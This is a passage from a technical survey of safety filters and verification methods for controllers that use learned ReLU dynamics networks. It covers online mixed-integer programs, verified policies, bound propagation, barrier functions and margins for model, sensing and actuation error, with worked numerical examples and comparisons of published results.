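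In the following task, Gurobi's degree-2 solutions had twice the error of Ipopt's (0.050 compared with 0.025). This may be because a more thorough solver exploits the relaxation's false predictions more fully.

Tighter pre-activation bounds improved speed and accuracy. In the following task, replacing interval bounds with dual bounds cut the degree-1 error from 0.055 to 0.042 and the degree-2 error from 0.051 to 0.025. In a relaxation, the bounds also change which action the controller chooses, which they don't do in the exact program.

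### How sound the online program is

Hu and colleagues illustrate the need for the worst-case index with three drives past an obstacle. MIND-SIS with its ordinary safety constraint avoided the obstacle. BOND with the same constraint hit it, because the vehicle did not end up where the program predicted. BOND with the worst-case constraint avoided it. The two-neuron example shows how such a collision can happen when a controller checks only an imagined next state. The drives show that this failure can occur in practice, but one successful drive is little evidence of safety, and the larger comparison measures errors and times rather than safety violations.

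The limits on each ReLU unit are sound, meaning they never exclude the network's true output. The online constraint also needs φ̄, the worst value over everything those limits allow, which Hu and colleagues approximate by sampling. Sampling can miss the worst case, so the estimate may be too low, but it is never too high. An action can therefore satisfy the constraint even though the relaxation allows an unsafe prediction, and that prediction may be the one the network actually makes.

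Random samples are particularly likely to miss the network's prediction, because a ReLU's true output always lies on the lower edges of the triangle. In the two-neuron example with u = 0.2, suppose the controller draws z₁ uniformly from 0.2 to 0.6 and z₂ uniformly from 0 to 0.4. A single draw looks safe 72% of the time, and ten draws all look safe about 4% of the time. The problem gets much worse with more units. If the worst case occurs when 100 outputs are all at the lower end of a range from 0 to 1, their minimum sum is 0, but even a million random draws would probably not include a sum below 35.

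The margin ζ has a similar weakness. The paper gives a proven formula for it but also allows the search for the index to approximate it as a parameter, and a value fitted this way is not guaranteed to bound the Taylor remainder. Hu and colleagues also warn that the degree-2 version may be unsound because Ipopt returns local solutions.

A controller can fix most of these problems with little extra computation. Backward bound propagation gives a proven upper limit on the linearized index, so it can replace the sampling. Checking the action with a forward pass through the exact network also catches errors from the sampling and the margin. When the action fails this check, the controller must run the exact program if there is time, or use a fallback.

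### Verifying a policy in advance

All these methods solve an optimization problem at every step. The alternative is to train a policy network and prove before deployment that its actions are safe. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) does this for a fixed number of steps K. It feeds the policy's action into a ReLU dynamics network, feeds the resulting state back into the policy, and repeats this K times. The result is one deep network that maps the initial state to the state after K steps.

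Methods that verify a fixed policy divide the set of initial states into boxes and use bound propagation to enclose all the states reachable from each box. If the enclosures for a box avoid the unsafe states at every step, the policy is safe from every initial state in that box. Because the policy already determines the action, the relaxation does not have to support a search over actions.

The bounds get looser with every step, and an ordinary policy soon becomes impossible to verify. Wu and colleagues therefore train the policy to be verifiable:

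1. They start with one step and lengthen the horizon gradually. The training loss combines the usual reward and safety terms with a penalty for enclosures that overlap unsafe states.
2. They store the regions that came close to violating safety at earlier steps and keep training on them, so that progress at step 20 does not undo the proof for step 10.
3. They split long horizons into segments and use the enclosure at the end of one segment as the input to the next. For a horizon of 20 steps in the lane-following task, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one region from 186 to 25 seconds.
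4. If some initial states still fail, they group them by type of violation and train a separate policy for each group. At the start of a run, the controller looks up which policy to use.

The table shows for how many steps every initial state could be verified, alongside the best result from five existing safe-learning methods. Each dynamics network had two hidden layers.

| Task | Units per layer | Verified steps | Best existing method | Policies needed | Reward (best existing method) |
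|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 8 | 1 | 214 (383) |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 10 | 50 | 13 | 2 | 401 (393) |
| Flat quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 4 | 401 (411) |
| Flat quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 364 (374) |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 16 | 15 | 4 | several | 122 (145) |

The verified policies lost much of the reward in lane following but little in most other tasks. Using separate policies made the largest difference for the 3D quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables, where a single policy was provably safe for only 75% of the initial regions.

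The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the existing methods don't train policies to be easy to verify. In lane following, their policies stayed safe from more than 99.9% of sampled initial states, even though the safety proofs covered at most eight steps. But in the vehicle and 3D quadrotor tasks, their policies also failed far more often in simulation.

The proofs cover short periods. The quadrotors take a step every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. Full runs lasted 500 steps. Wu and colleagues simulated the verified policies from ten million sampled initial states, and every run stayed safe. This suggests that failures are rare from similar starting states, but it does not prove safety beyond step K. They acknowledge that the K-step guarantee is clearly weaker than forward invariance. It would be as strong if the enclosure after K steps lay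 entirely inside the initial set, because the proof would then apply again from there. A policy that flies to a distant goal cannot meet this condition because it does not return to its initial set.

The results also don't show that verifying a policy allows larger dynamics networks. The networks here had 12 to 32 ReLU units, far fewer than the 100 to 300 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The verifier has to handle many copies of the dynamics and the policy in sequence, while MIND-SIS and BOND need a single copy of the dynamics.

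Verifying a policy moves nearly all the computation offline. At run time the controller only evaluates a small network. It doesn't have to search for a safe action, because the proof shows that the policy supplies one at each of the K steps. But the proof holds only for one dynamics network, one set of initial states, and obstacles whose positions or movements are known beforehand. If any of these change, the designer has to verify the policy again and perhaps retrain it.

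An online program can filter the actions proposed by any policy, including one that is still learning, and can respond to an obstacle that appears during the run. However, it must be solved at every step, and it depends on the index leaving a safe action available. A verified policy can serve as a fallback when the online solver runs out of time. It is a better fallback than an untested braking rule, provided that the current state lies in the set for which the proof holds.

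### Bound propagation during planning and for barrier functions

Faster software is making it possible to compute such enclosures while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, sample many sequences of actions, enclose the states that each could lead to, and penalize sequences whose enclosure is large or touches an unsafe region. On a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped object, their planner made about ten decisions per second. For a network with three hidden layers of 96 units and a horizon of ten steps, they computed enclosures about 100 times faster than a standard bound-propagation method, and the enclosures were only slightly looser.

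Their planner needs enclosures because it is given only a box of possible robot states and must cover the predictions for all of them. If the state were known exactly and the action were fixed, one forward pass would give the network's prediction without any relaxation. The enclosures are sound, but the planner treats safety as a penalty rather than a constraint, so it does not guarantee safe actions. It can still select a sequence whose enclosure touches an unsafe region if every alternative scores worse.

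Bound propagation can help offline to ensure that a safety index leaves a safe action at every state. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) divides the safe set into regions and bounds a dynamics network between two linear functions in each. It uses these bounds to construct a barrier function that gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for a chosen number of steps under random noise. When that probability is too low, a linear program finds corrective actions. This works because the action is a separate term added to the network's output, so the dynamics are affine in the action.

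Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check barrier functions that are neural networks. They divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and compute linear bounds on the barrier function, its gradient and the dynamics in each piece. If the resulting lower bound on the barrier condition is nowhere negative, the condition holds throughout the piece. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the piece and try again. Verifying two barrier networks with two layers of 64 units took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear conditions. Another network of the same size took 36 minutes and required three million pieces, so the running time depends heavily on the problem.

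This would be a stronger test for BOND's index than sampling, because it covers whole regions and splits them only where the bounds are too loose. Vertovec and colleagues assume that the dynamics are affine in the action, so the best action is always at one of its limits. They note that bound propagation can also handle neural network dynamics, but if the network takes the action as an input, the best action is no longer guaranteed to be at a limit. The designer would then have to propose an action for each region, for example by solving the exact program at its center, and use bound propagation to prove that the action works for every state there. If the proof fails, either the region is too large or the action is wrong, so the designer would split the region and propose new actions.

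## What survives when the network is wrong

Wei and Liu tested MIND-SIS with the dynamics network itself as the simulated vehicle, to keep model error out of the comparison. They warn that the chosen actions may be unsafe for the real system. The learned indices completed 200 tasks without a violation, which is evidence about the indices and the solver but not about a real vehicle.

A weaker guarantee still holds for the real system if its behavior never differs from the prediction by more than a known amount.

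### The guarantee with a bounded error

Let the real system change at the rate f(x, u) + w, where f is the network's prediction and w is the model error. Suppose that ‖w‖ is at most e for every state and action that can occur. After one step, the real state is then at most e·dt away from the predicted one. If k is the Lipschitz constant of φ, the two values of φ differ by at most k·e·dt. An action that satisfies the decrease condition according to the network therefore guarantees

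φ(real next state) ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt} + k·e·dt.

Suppose γ ≥ k·e and the current index is at most k·e·dt. Then φ(x) − γdt is at most 0, so the maximum is 0 and the next index is also at most k·e·dt. The system stays in this slightly enlarged set as long as the controller finds an action that satisfies the decrease condition. If the system starts outside the set, the index falls by at least (γ − k·e)dt per step until the system enters it. If γ is smaller than k·e, the errors can raise the index faster than the condition lowers it, and the index can grow without limit.

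To keep the real system at φ ≤ 0, the controller can subtract the possible error in advance:

φ(x′) ≤ max{0, φ(x) − γdt} − k·e·dt.

The error then uses up the margin at worst, and the real next state satisfies the original decrease condition.

In the two-neuron program, the predicted next state is 0.5 − |u|, with dt = 1 and u between −1 and 1. Without a margin, the program returns u = 0.5, for a predicted next state of 0. If e = 0.1, the real next state can be as high as 0.1. With the margin, the predicted state must be at most −0.1, which requires |u| ≥ 0.6. The program then returns u = 0.6, and the real next state is at most 0.

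If e = 0.6, the margin requires |u| ≥ 1.1, and no allowed action is that large. Leaving out the margin does not help, because the network predicts that full effort lowers the state by only 0.5 per step. An error of 0.6 can therefore still raise the state by 0.1 at every step. In this example, no controller can guarantee any bound on the state once e exceeds 0.5.

In general, the controller must be able to lower the index at a rate of k·e or more wherever the system is at the edge of the set it should stay in. Faster sampling shrinks the overshoot k·e·dt but does not change this rate. The linearized constraint shows the difference between model error and the Taylor error:

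∇φ(x)·f(x, u) ≤ max{−φ(x)/dt, −γ} − ½M²Hdt − k·e.

The Taylor term ½M²Hdt vanishes as dt goes to zero, while k·e stays the same.

For the learned collision-avoidance index, k is at least 4.1, so an error bound of 0.15 requires the index to fall at a rate of about 0.62. A vehicle driving straight at the obstacle can achieve this, because full braking lowers the index at about 16. A stationary vehicle with the obstacle directly to its side can't lower the index fast enough, so near the boundary the linearized program has no solution, as with the Taylor margin.

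### Errors in one step and over many steps

The bound k·e·dt does not grow with time because the controller measures the state again before every decision. Each measurement includes the effect of the previous step's error, so the next prediction starts from the system's actual state.

A controller that plans several steps ahead has no such correction within the plan. Its second prediction starts from a state that is already wrong, and the network may respond differently there. Let k_f be the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, and let Eₙ be the largest possible distance between the planned and the real state after n steps. Then

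Eₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + k_f·dt)Eₙ + e·dt, which gives Eₙ ≤ e((1 + k_f·dt)ⁿ − 1)/k_f.

With e = 0.15, dt = 0.1 and k_f = 2, which is about the smallest possible value for the vehicle, the bound grows quickly:

| Steps without a new measurement | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 2.8 |

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) measured the effect of feedback by executing the same plans with and without it. Without feedback, the system carried out the planned actions. With feedback, the controller measured the state at each step and chose the action that, according to the network, would lead back to the plan. On a test system with two state variables, the largest deviation from the plan averaged 12.8 without feedback and 0.10 with it. For a simulated quadrotor, the averages were 0.020 and 0.003.

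Feedback helped only where the network was accurate. When a simpler planner produced plans that left the region covered by training data, feedback raised the quadrotor's average deviation from 4.3 to 10.6, because the corrections came from the same inaccurate network. The method also needs at least as many action components as state variables. A robot arm with velocity control meets this requirement, but Wei and Liu's vehicle does not.

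### Solvers find the optimistic errors

All of this depends on e, which can't be determined from the average error, the usual measure of a network's quality. For example, Wei and Liu's network with two hidden layers of 100 units has an average error of 0.138, which could come from an error of 0.1 on 99% of inputs and 3.9 on the remaining 1%.

In practice too, a network with a low average error can make large errors at some inputs. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that predicts 50 future states of a simple system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. The paper's verifier proved that the error stayed below 0.1 on 99% of the input range, but it also found 29 inputs where the error exceeded 0.1.

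An optimizer makes rare errors much more likely to matter because it searches for actions that look good. Suppose the controller considers 1,000 unsafe actions, each with a true φ of 0.05, and the network's errors in predicting φ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average absolute error is only 0.016, and each action has a 0.6% chance of wrongly looking safe. But on average about six of the 1,000 will look safe, and the controller has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one.

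Errors at neighboring actions are not independent in a real network, so there are fewer separate chances for a mistake, but an exact solver searches every allowed action, not just 1,000. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, describe the same problem for mixed-integer programs with learned constraints in general. Optimization algorithms move toward extreme points, so they systematically exploit small errors, and the solutions often violate the true constraints.

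A safety filter is especially vulnerable to model error because its corrections usually put the predicted next state exactly on the boundary of the safe set. Any optimistic error in that prediction makes the real next state unsafe.

Wang, Lozano and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks*, ask whether a network's output can be trusted at the point an optimizer picks. They note that errors tend to grow where training data is sparse, so other researchers restrict solutions to points near the data. A controller could do this by requiring the current state and chosen action, taken as a pair, to be close to a recorded pair. But this constraint can exclude the only safe action, such as an emergency maneuver missing from the data.

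One remedy is to train several networks on random resamples of the data and optimize their average prediction. On four test functions, this gave better and more consistent solutions than a single network. Averaging cancels errors that differ between networks, but not errors they all share because of a gap in the data.

For safety, it makes more sense to use a stricter rule that requires most or all of the networks to predict a safe next state. Ovalle and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind and note that it works well in experiments but has no formal guarantee. The method also adds a full set of binary variables for each network, so five networks with 200 ReLU units each can need 1,000 binary variables.

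### Where an error bound can come from

A designer can obtain a value for e in several ways, and each replaces the missing knowledge with a different assumption.

| Method | Error bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sample maximum | largest error in the data | the data contains the worst case |
| Lipschitz covering | largest error in the data plus a term for the gaps | the error changes no faster than estimated |
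| Certification | proven for the whole input range | the designer has correct equations |
| Conformal prediction | a high quantile of the errors | the chosen action is like the calibration data |

The **sample maximum**, the largest error found on a set of samples, is the easiest to compute. If N fresh samples are drawn independently from the inputs the controller will meet, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/N of those inputs have a larger error. With 10,000 samples, that is 0.03%. At ten decisions per second, this still allows a larger error every five or six minutes on average, and the calculation doesn't limit how large that error can be. The calculation also fails if the samples are the training data, on which the network is usually more accurate, or if an optimizer picks the inputs.

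A **Lipschitz covering** argument extends the bound to the gaps between samples. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the error, which is the difference between the real and the predicted dynamics. If every input is within a distance b of a sample and the largest error at a sample is e₀, the error is at most e₀ + L·b everywhere. An illustration by Knuth and colleagues has e₀ = 0.116, L = 0.192 and b = 0.363, which gives a bound of 0.186.

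The weak point is L, which nobody can compute without knowing the real dynamics, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from data. They measure how fast the error changes between many random pairs of samples, record the largest value in each batch, fit a distribution to these maxima, and use its upper end as the estimate. They add a safety allowance so that the estimate is high enough with a chosen probability, 97.5% in their experiments. This probability is exact only as the batch size goes to infinity. The real system must also be deterministic, since two different outcomes for the same input would make L infinite.

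In return, the guarantee covers all time steps at once instead of each step separately. Knuth and colleagues planned 500 quadrotor paths around obstacles using this error bound as the safety distance, and none ended in a collision.

Covering the inputs takes a lot of data. A regular grid with b = 0.1 over the vehicle's full range of states and actions would need about 1.7 trillion samples, or about 13 million if the designer uses the fact that the vehicle's position does not affect how it moves. For the quadrotor, Knuth and colleagues used nine million training samples from a narrow range around hovering. They restrict their planner to a trusted region near the data, where the bound holds.

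**Certification** proves a bound on the network's error without relying on samples, but it needs equations for the real dynamics. Even with such equations, a designer may want a network, because a mixed-integer program can encode ReLU units exactly but not sines or products of variables. Mathiesen and colleagues divide the input range into boxes. In each box, they replace the equations with a linear approximation whose error has a proven limit, and a network verifier searches for an input where the network differs too much from the approximation. If the verifier finds none, the bound holds throughout the box. If it finds one, they check the violation against the original equations and split the box if the violation is not real.

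Certifying networks with three hidden layers of 64 units took under two minutes for each of ten systems with up to seven variables. An older method based on the solver dReal failed to finish within an hour for eight of the ten. The bound may differ between boxes and between outputs, so a controller could look up a smaller e for its current state.

The same method can compute a guaranteed bound Δ on the difference between two networks, which a designer needs after compressing a model. Mathiesen and colleagues proved that a network with five layers of 128 units stays within 0.6 of one with five layers of 1,024 units. The proof took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes for a system with only three state variables.

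*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) first sets an error bound, then designs a robust controller that tolerates errors within that bound, and finally selects data and trains the network until it provably meets the bound. That network imitates a controller, but a designer could train a dynamics network in the same order. In either case, the proof covers only the difference between the network and the equations, so any friction or wear that the equations leave out needs a separate margin.

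**Conformal prediction** gives a statistical bound on the network's error with few assumptions about the network. Ovalle and colleagues train a second model to estimate the size of that error at each input. On separate calibration data, they divide each actual error by its estimate and take a high quantile q of these ratios. The program then requires the prediction to satisfy the constraint even if it is off by q times the estimated error. This margin is wide where the network is unreliable and narrow elsewhere. If the second model is also a ReLU network, the program can encode it the same way.

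For a new input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, the true value lies within the margin with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. An action picked by an optimizer is not drawn this way, so Ovalle and colleagues assume that, among truly feasible actions and among infeasible ones, passing the constraint does not affect the probability that the margin covers the true value. They call this assumption mild, but it excludes the selection effect they warn about in their introduction.

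Without it, the method still limits the share of unsafe actions that pass to α, but most of the accepted actions could be unsafe. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 possible actions are unsafe and α is 5%. Up to 495 unsafe actions may pass, along with at most 100 safe ones, so more than 80% of the accepted actions could be unsafe.

The probability also applies to each decision separately. To reach 95% for a run of 1,000 steps by adding up the failure probabilities, α must be 0.00005, and the calibration set then needs about 20,000 points.

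A controller can test the bound during operation, however the bound was obtained. If the measured next state differs from the prediction by more than e·dt plus the measurement error, e was too small. The test detects the error only after the step, when it may be too late. The solver tends to choose actions with overly optimistic predictions, so a reinforcement-learning agent at least collects data that corrects the network on those actions.

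### Three kinds of error in one program

Model error is not the only reason why the real next state differs from the prediction. Sensors measure the state imprecisely, and motors carry out commands imprecisely. In *System-level Safety Guard* (2023, published in 2024), Li and colleagues build all three errors into a mixed-integer program with a ReLU dynamics network. Their network predicts the next state directly instead of its rate of change, and they assume a known limit on each error:

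- Prediction: each component of the predicted next state is off by at most εₓ.
- Sensing: each component of the measured state is off by at most ε_y.
- Actuation: each component of the action that the machine carries out differs from the command by at most εᵤ.

The controller therefore has only a box that contains the true state and a second box, centered on its command, that contains the true action. The network has to map these boxes to a box that contains every possible next state. This uses interval arithmetic, like the calculation of pre-activation bounds, but here the solver chooses the command, so the intervals are variables in the program.

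For each ReLU unit, let p and q be the lower and upper ends of its pre-activation interval, and a and b those of its output interval. The fixed numbers l and h are bounds that hold for all inputs. As in the box method for control invariant sets, each unit has three binary variables, here δ_off, δ_on and δ_mixed, and exactly one of them must be 1. The constraints are

- a ≥ p, a ≥ 0, a ≤ p − l(δ_off + δ_mixed), a ≤ hδ_on
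- b ≥ q, b ≥ 0, b ≤ q − lδ_off, b ≤ h(δ_mixed + δ_on).

If δ_off = 1, both ends of the output interval [a, b] are 0. If δ_on = 1, the output interval equals the pre-activation interval. If δ_mixed = 1, the output interval runs from 0 to q, the upper end of the pre-activation interval. The next layer's lower bounds use a for positive weights and b for negative ones, and its upper bounds do the reverse.

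At the output, the program widens the box by εₓ on every side and requires that it not intersect any obstacle. The objective is to minimize the distance from the reference to the farthest point of the box. Without sensing and actuation errors, the intervals shrink to single points, and the ordinary encoding with one binary variable per unstable neuron gives the same result.

In the two-neuron example, let the prediction error be at most 0.1, the sensing error 0.02 and the actuation error 0.05. For a command u of at least 0.05, the first unit is on and the second off for every action that the machine might carry out. The highest possible next state is

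0.02 + 0.5 − (u − 0.05) + 0.1 = 0.67 − u,

so the smallest safe positive command is 0.67, compared with 0.5 without errors.

Li and colleagues prove that if the current state is safe and the program has a solution, the real next state is safe for every combination of errors within the limits. Loose intervals can rule out safe commands, but the box still contains every possible next state.

They tested the method on two simulated robots. The first was a point that moves up to 0.25 per step in each direction, with a limit of 0.05 on each of the three errors. They set its network's four ReLU units by hand to reproduce the motion exactly apart from the noise, so the error limit was correct by construction. The errors can add up to 0.15 on each side, more than half the largest possible step. The robot still passed through a maze without a collision, at 0.16 seconds per decision.

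The second robot was a car 2 meters wide with a wheelbase of 5 meters. Its speed was between 2 and 5 meters per second, and the time step was 0.1 seconds. Its network had two hidden layers, with 8 and 4 units. A separate localization algorithm supplied a region guaranteed to contain the car. Unlike Wei and Liu, they simulated the car with its actual equations of motion, so the network's predictions were sometimes wrong. The car drove through its maze without a collision. Each decision took 0.14 seconds on average, which is longer than the time step.

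The car's error limits were 2 centimeters for each position coordinate and 1.5 degrees for the heading. The car can turn by at most 3.2 degrees in one step, so the heading limit is almost half the largest possible turn. A bigger network would probably predict the heading better, but it would add binary variables, and the mixed-integer program would take even longer to solve.

Li and colleagues set these limits to the largest errors in the data set they also used to train the network. They leave the reliability of such limits to other work. The safety proof holds for any correct limits, but the experiment does not establish that these were correct.

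They also state that a solution at one step does not guarantee one at the next, so the method lacks persistent feasibility. For example, the car cannot drive slower than 2 meters per second, and its tightest turn has a radius of about 7.3 meters. If it is closer than that to a long wall and heading straight for it, it will hit the wall, even though the program keeps finding solutions until shortly before the collision.

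### Uncertainty that depends on the action

Using a single number e for the error assumes that the error is equally large for every action. This can be needlessly strict, for instance when the unknown is how strongly the system responds to the action. In *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2022) describe the uncertainty as a set of possible models and require the action to be safe under each one. Their models are affine in the action, so each model contributes one linear inequality. If the set contains infinitely many models, there are infinitely many inequalities, and the problem is called a semi-infinite program. It is still convex, because the actions that satisfy any collection of linear inequalities form a convex set.

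A cutting-plane method solves it with a finite number of inequalities at a time:

1. Solve the quadratic program with the inequalities collected so far.
2. Find the possible model that this action violates most.
3. If there is a violation, add that model's inequality and return to step 1. Otherwise, the action is safe under every model.

Suppose a robot has to slow down at a rate of at least 1, and an action u between 0 and 2 slows it at the rate b·u. The factor b depends on an unknown load and lies between 1 and 3. If we first assume b = 2, the smallest sufficient action is u = 0.5. The worst model for this action is b = 1, which gives a rate of only 0.5. Adding the inequality u ≥ 1 for this model raises the action to u = 1, which is enough for every load.

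A constant error bound forces the controller to take a larger action. If the model predicts 2u, the error |b − 2|u can be as large as 2, so the controller must satisfy 2u − 2 ≥ 1, or u ≥ 1.5. If the action limit were 1.2, the controller would find no safe action using this bound, even though u = 1 is safe.

Wei and colleagues observed the same effect on a simulated Segway with an uncertain motor constant. The controller with a constant error bound never moved the vehicle, while their two methods kept it safe while allowing it to move.

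One of the two methods encloses the possible models in a polytope, as in the example. The other encloses them in an ellipsoid, which replaces the infinitely many inequalities with a single curved one and is a natural choice for normally distributed errors. They compared the methods on a robot arm near a wall, with an uncertain mass for the second link. The mass followed a truncated normal distribution, but it enters the equations nonlinearly, so the resulting models did not follow one. An ellipsoid meant to contain 99.7% of the models missed part of the true set. In one test with a 95% ellipsoid, the arm violated the safety limit. The polytope covered the models better, but they built it from 50 sampled models, so, like a sample maximum, it can miss more extreme cases that were not sampled.

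They also bound φ when the real system lies outside the assumed set. In continuous time, their controller keeps φ̇ ≤ −α(φ) for every assumed model, where α is an increasing function as in the barrier condition. If the real dynamics lie at most e outside the assumed set, φ stays at or below α⁻¹(k·e). With α(φ) = φ/dt, this bound is k·e·dt, the same as in discrete time.

Measurements on the arm agree with the formula. The assumed masses ranged from 0.1 to 1.9.

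| Real mass | Largest index observed | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 32.09 | 256.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.41 | 3.51 |
| 1.0 | −0.0013 | 0.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.51 | 8.75 |

The limit always holds, but it is usually several times too high. A very light arm is the worst case, because the same torque accelerates it much more than any assumed model predicts.

A ReLU dynamics network is not affine in the action, so this method does not apply to it directly. Wei and colleagues point out that any system becomes affine if the controller sets the rate at which the action changes and treats the action as part of the state. The action then responds with a delay, which the safety index must account for. A designer could also keep the mixed-integer program and use only the cutting-plane idea. With an ensemble of networks, the controller would solve the program with one network, check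 the action on the others by forward passes, and add the network that predicts the worst violation to the program. It would then rarely need the binary variables of all the networks at once.

### Checking the result against the original equations

If equations for the real system exist, a designer can use the network to find a safe set and then check that set against the equations. The guarantee then does not depend on an error bound for the network. Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, do this for systems that are affine in the action and whose actions are limited.

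One approach is to first choose an ordinary feedback controller and train a small ReLU network to imitate how the system moves under it. The network divides the state space into cells and is affine in each, so a linear program can find a barrier function that is affine on the same cells. The barrier function is valid for the network but not necessarily for the real system.

The check covers only the boundary of the resulting safe set, which consists of finitely many flat pieces, each with a constant outward direction. A solver searches each piece for a state where the real system moves outward under every allowed action. If it finds one, Samanipour and Poonawala compute the difference between the network and the equations at that state. Without changing the network, they add an uncertainty of this size to the affected cell only, solve the linear program again and repeat the check.

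The uncertainty in a cell comes from individual counterexamples, so it may be smaller than the network's largest error there. The guarantee still holds because it comes from the final check, which uses the real equations and no estimate of the network's error. The uncertainty only helps the linear program find a better candidate.

| System | State variables | ReLU units | Total time | Time for checking |
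|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with limited torque | 2 | 8 | 46 s | 12 s |
| Polynomial test system | 2 | 20 | 80 s | 23 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 15 | 1,466 s | 117 s |

Samanipour and Poonawala call the check exact, but they solve it with standard nonlinear solvers, which may stop at a local minimum and miss a counterexample. An unsafe set would then pass the check. Proven bounds over each boundary piece, like those that Mathiesen and colleagues compute for their boxes, would prevent this but require more computation.

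For MIND-SIS, a check of this kind could show that the real system has a safe action at every boundary state. The online program would still choose its actions with the network, and an action that the network wrongly predicts to be safe could take the system out of the set. The controller would therefore have to keep the margin k·e·dt or evaluate the equations at the chosen action before sending it to the machine. That evaluation takes very little time and replaces the network's prediction with the best available one. A designer who has no equations has to rely on e.
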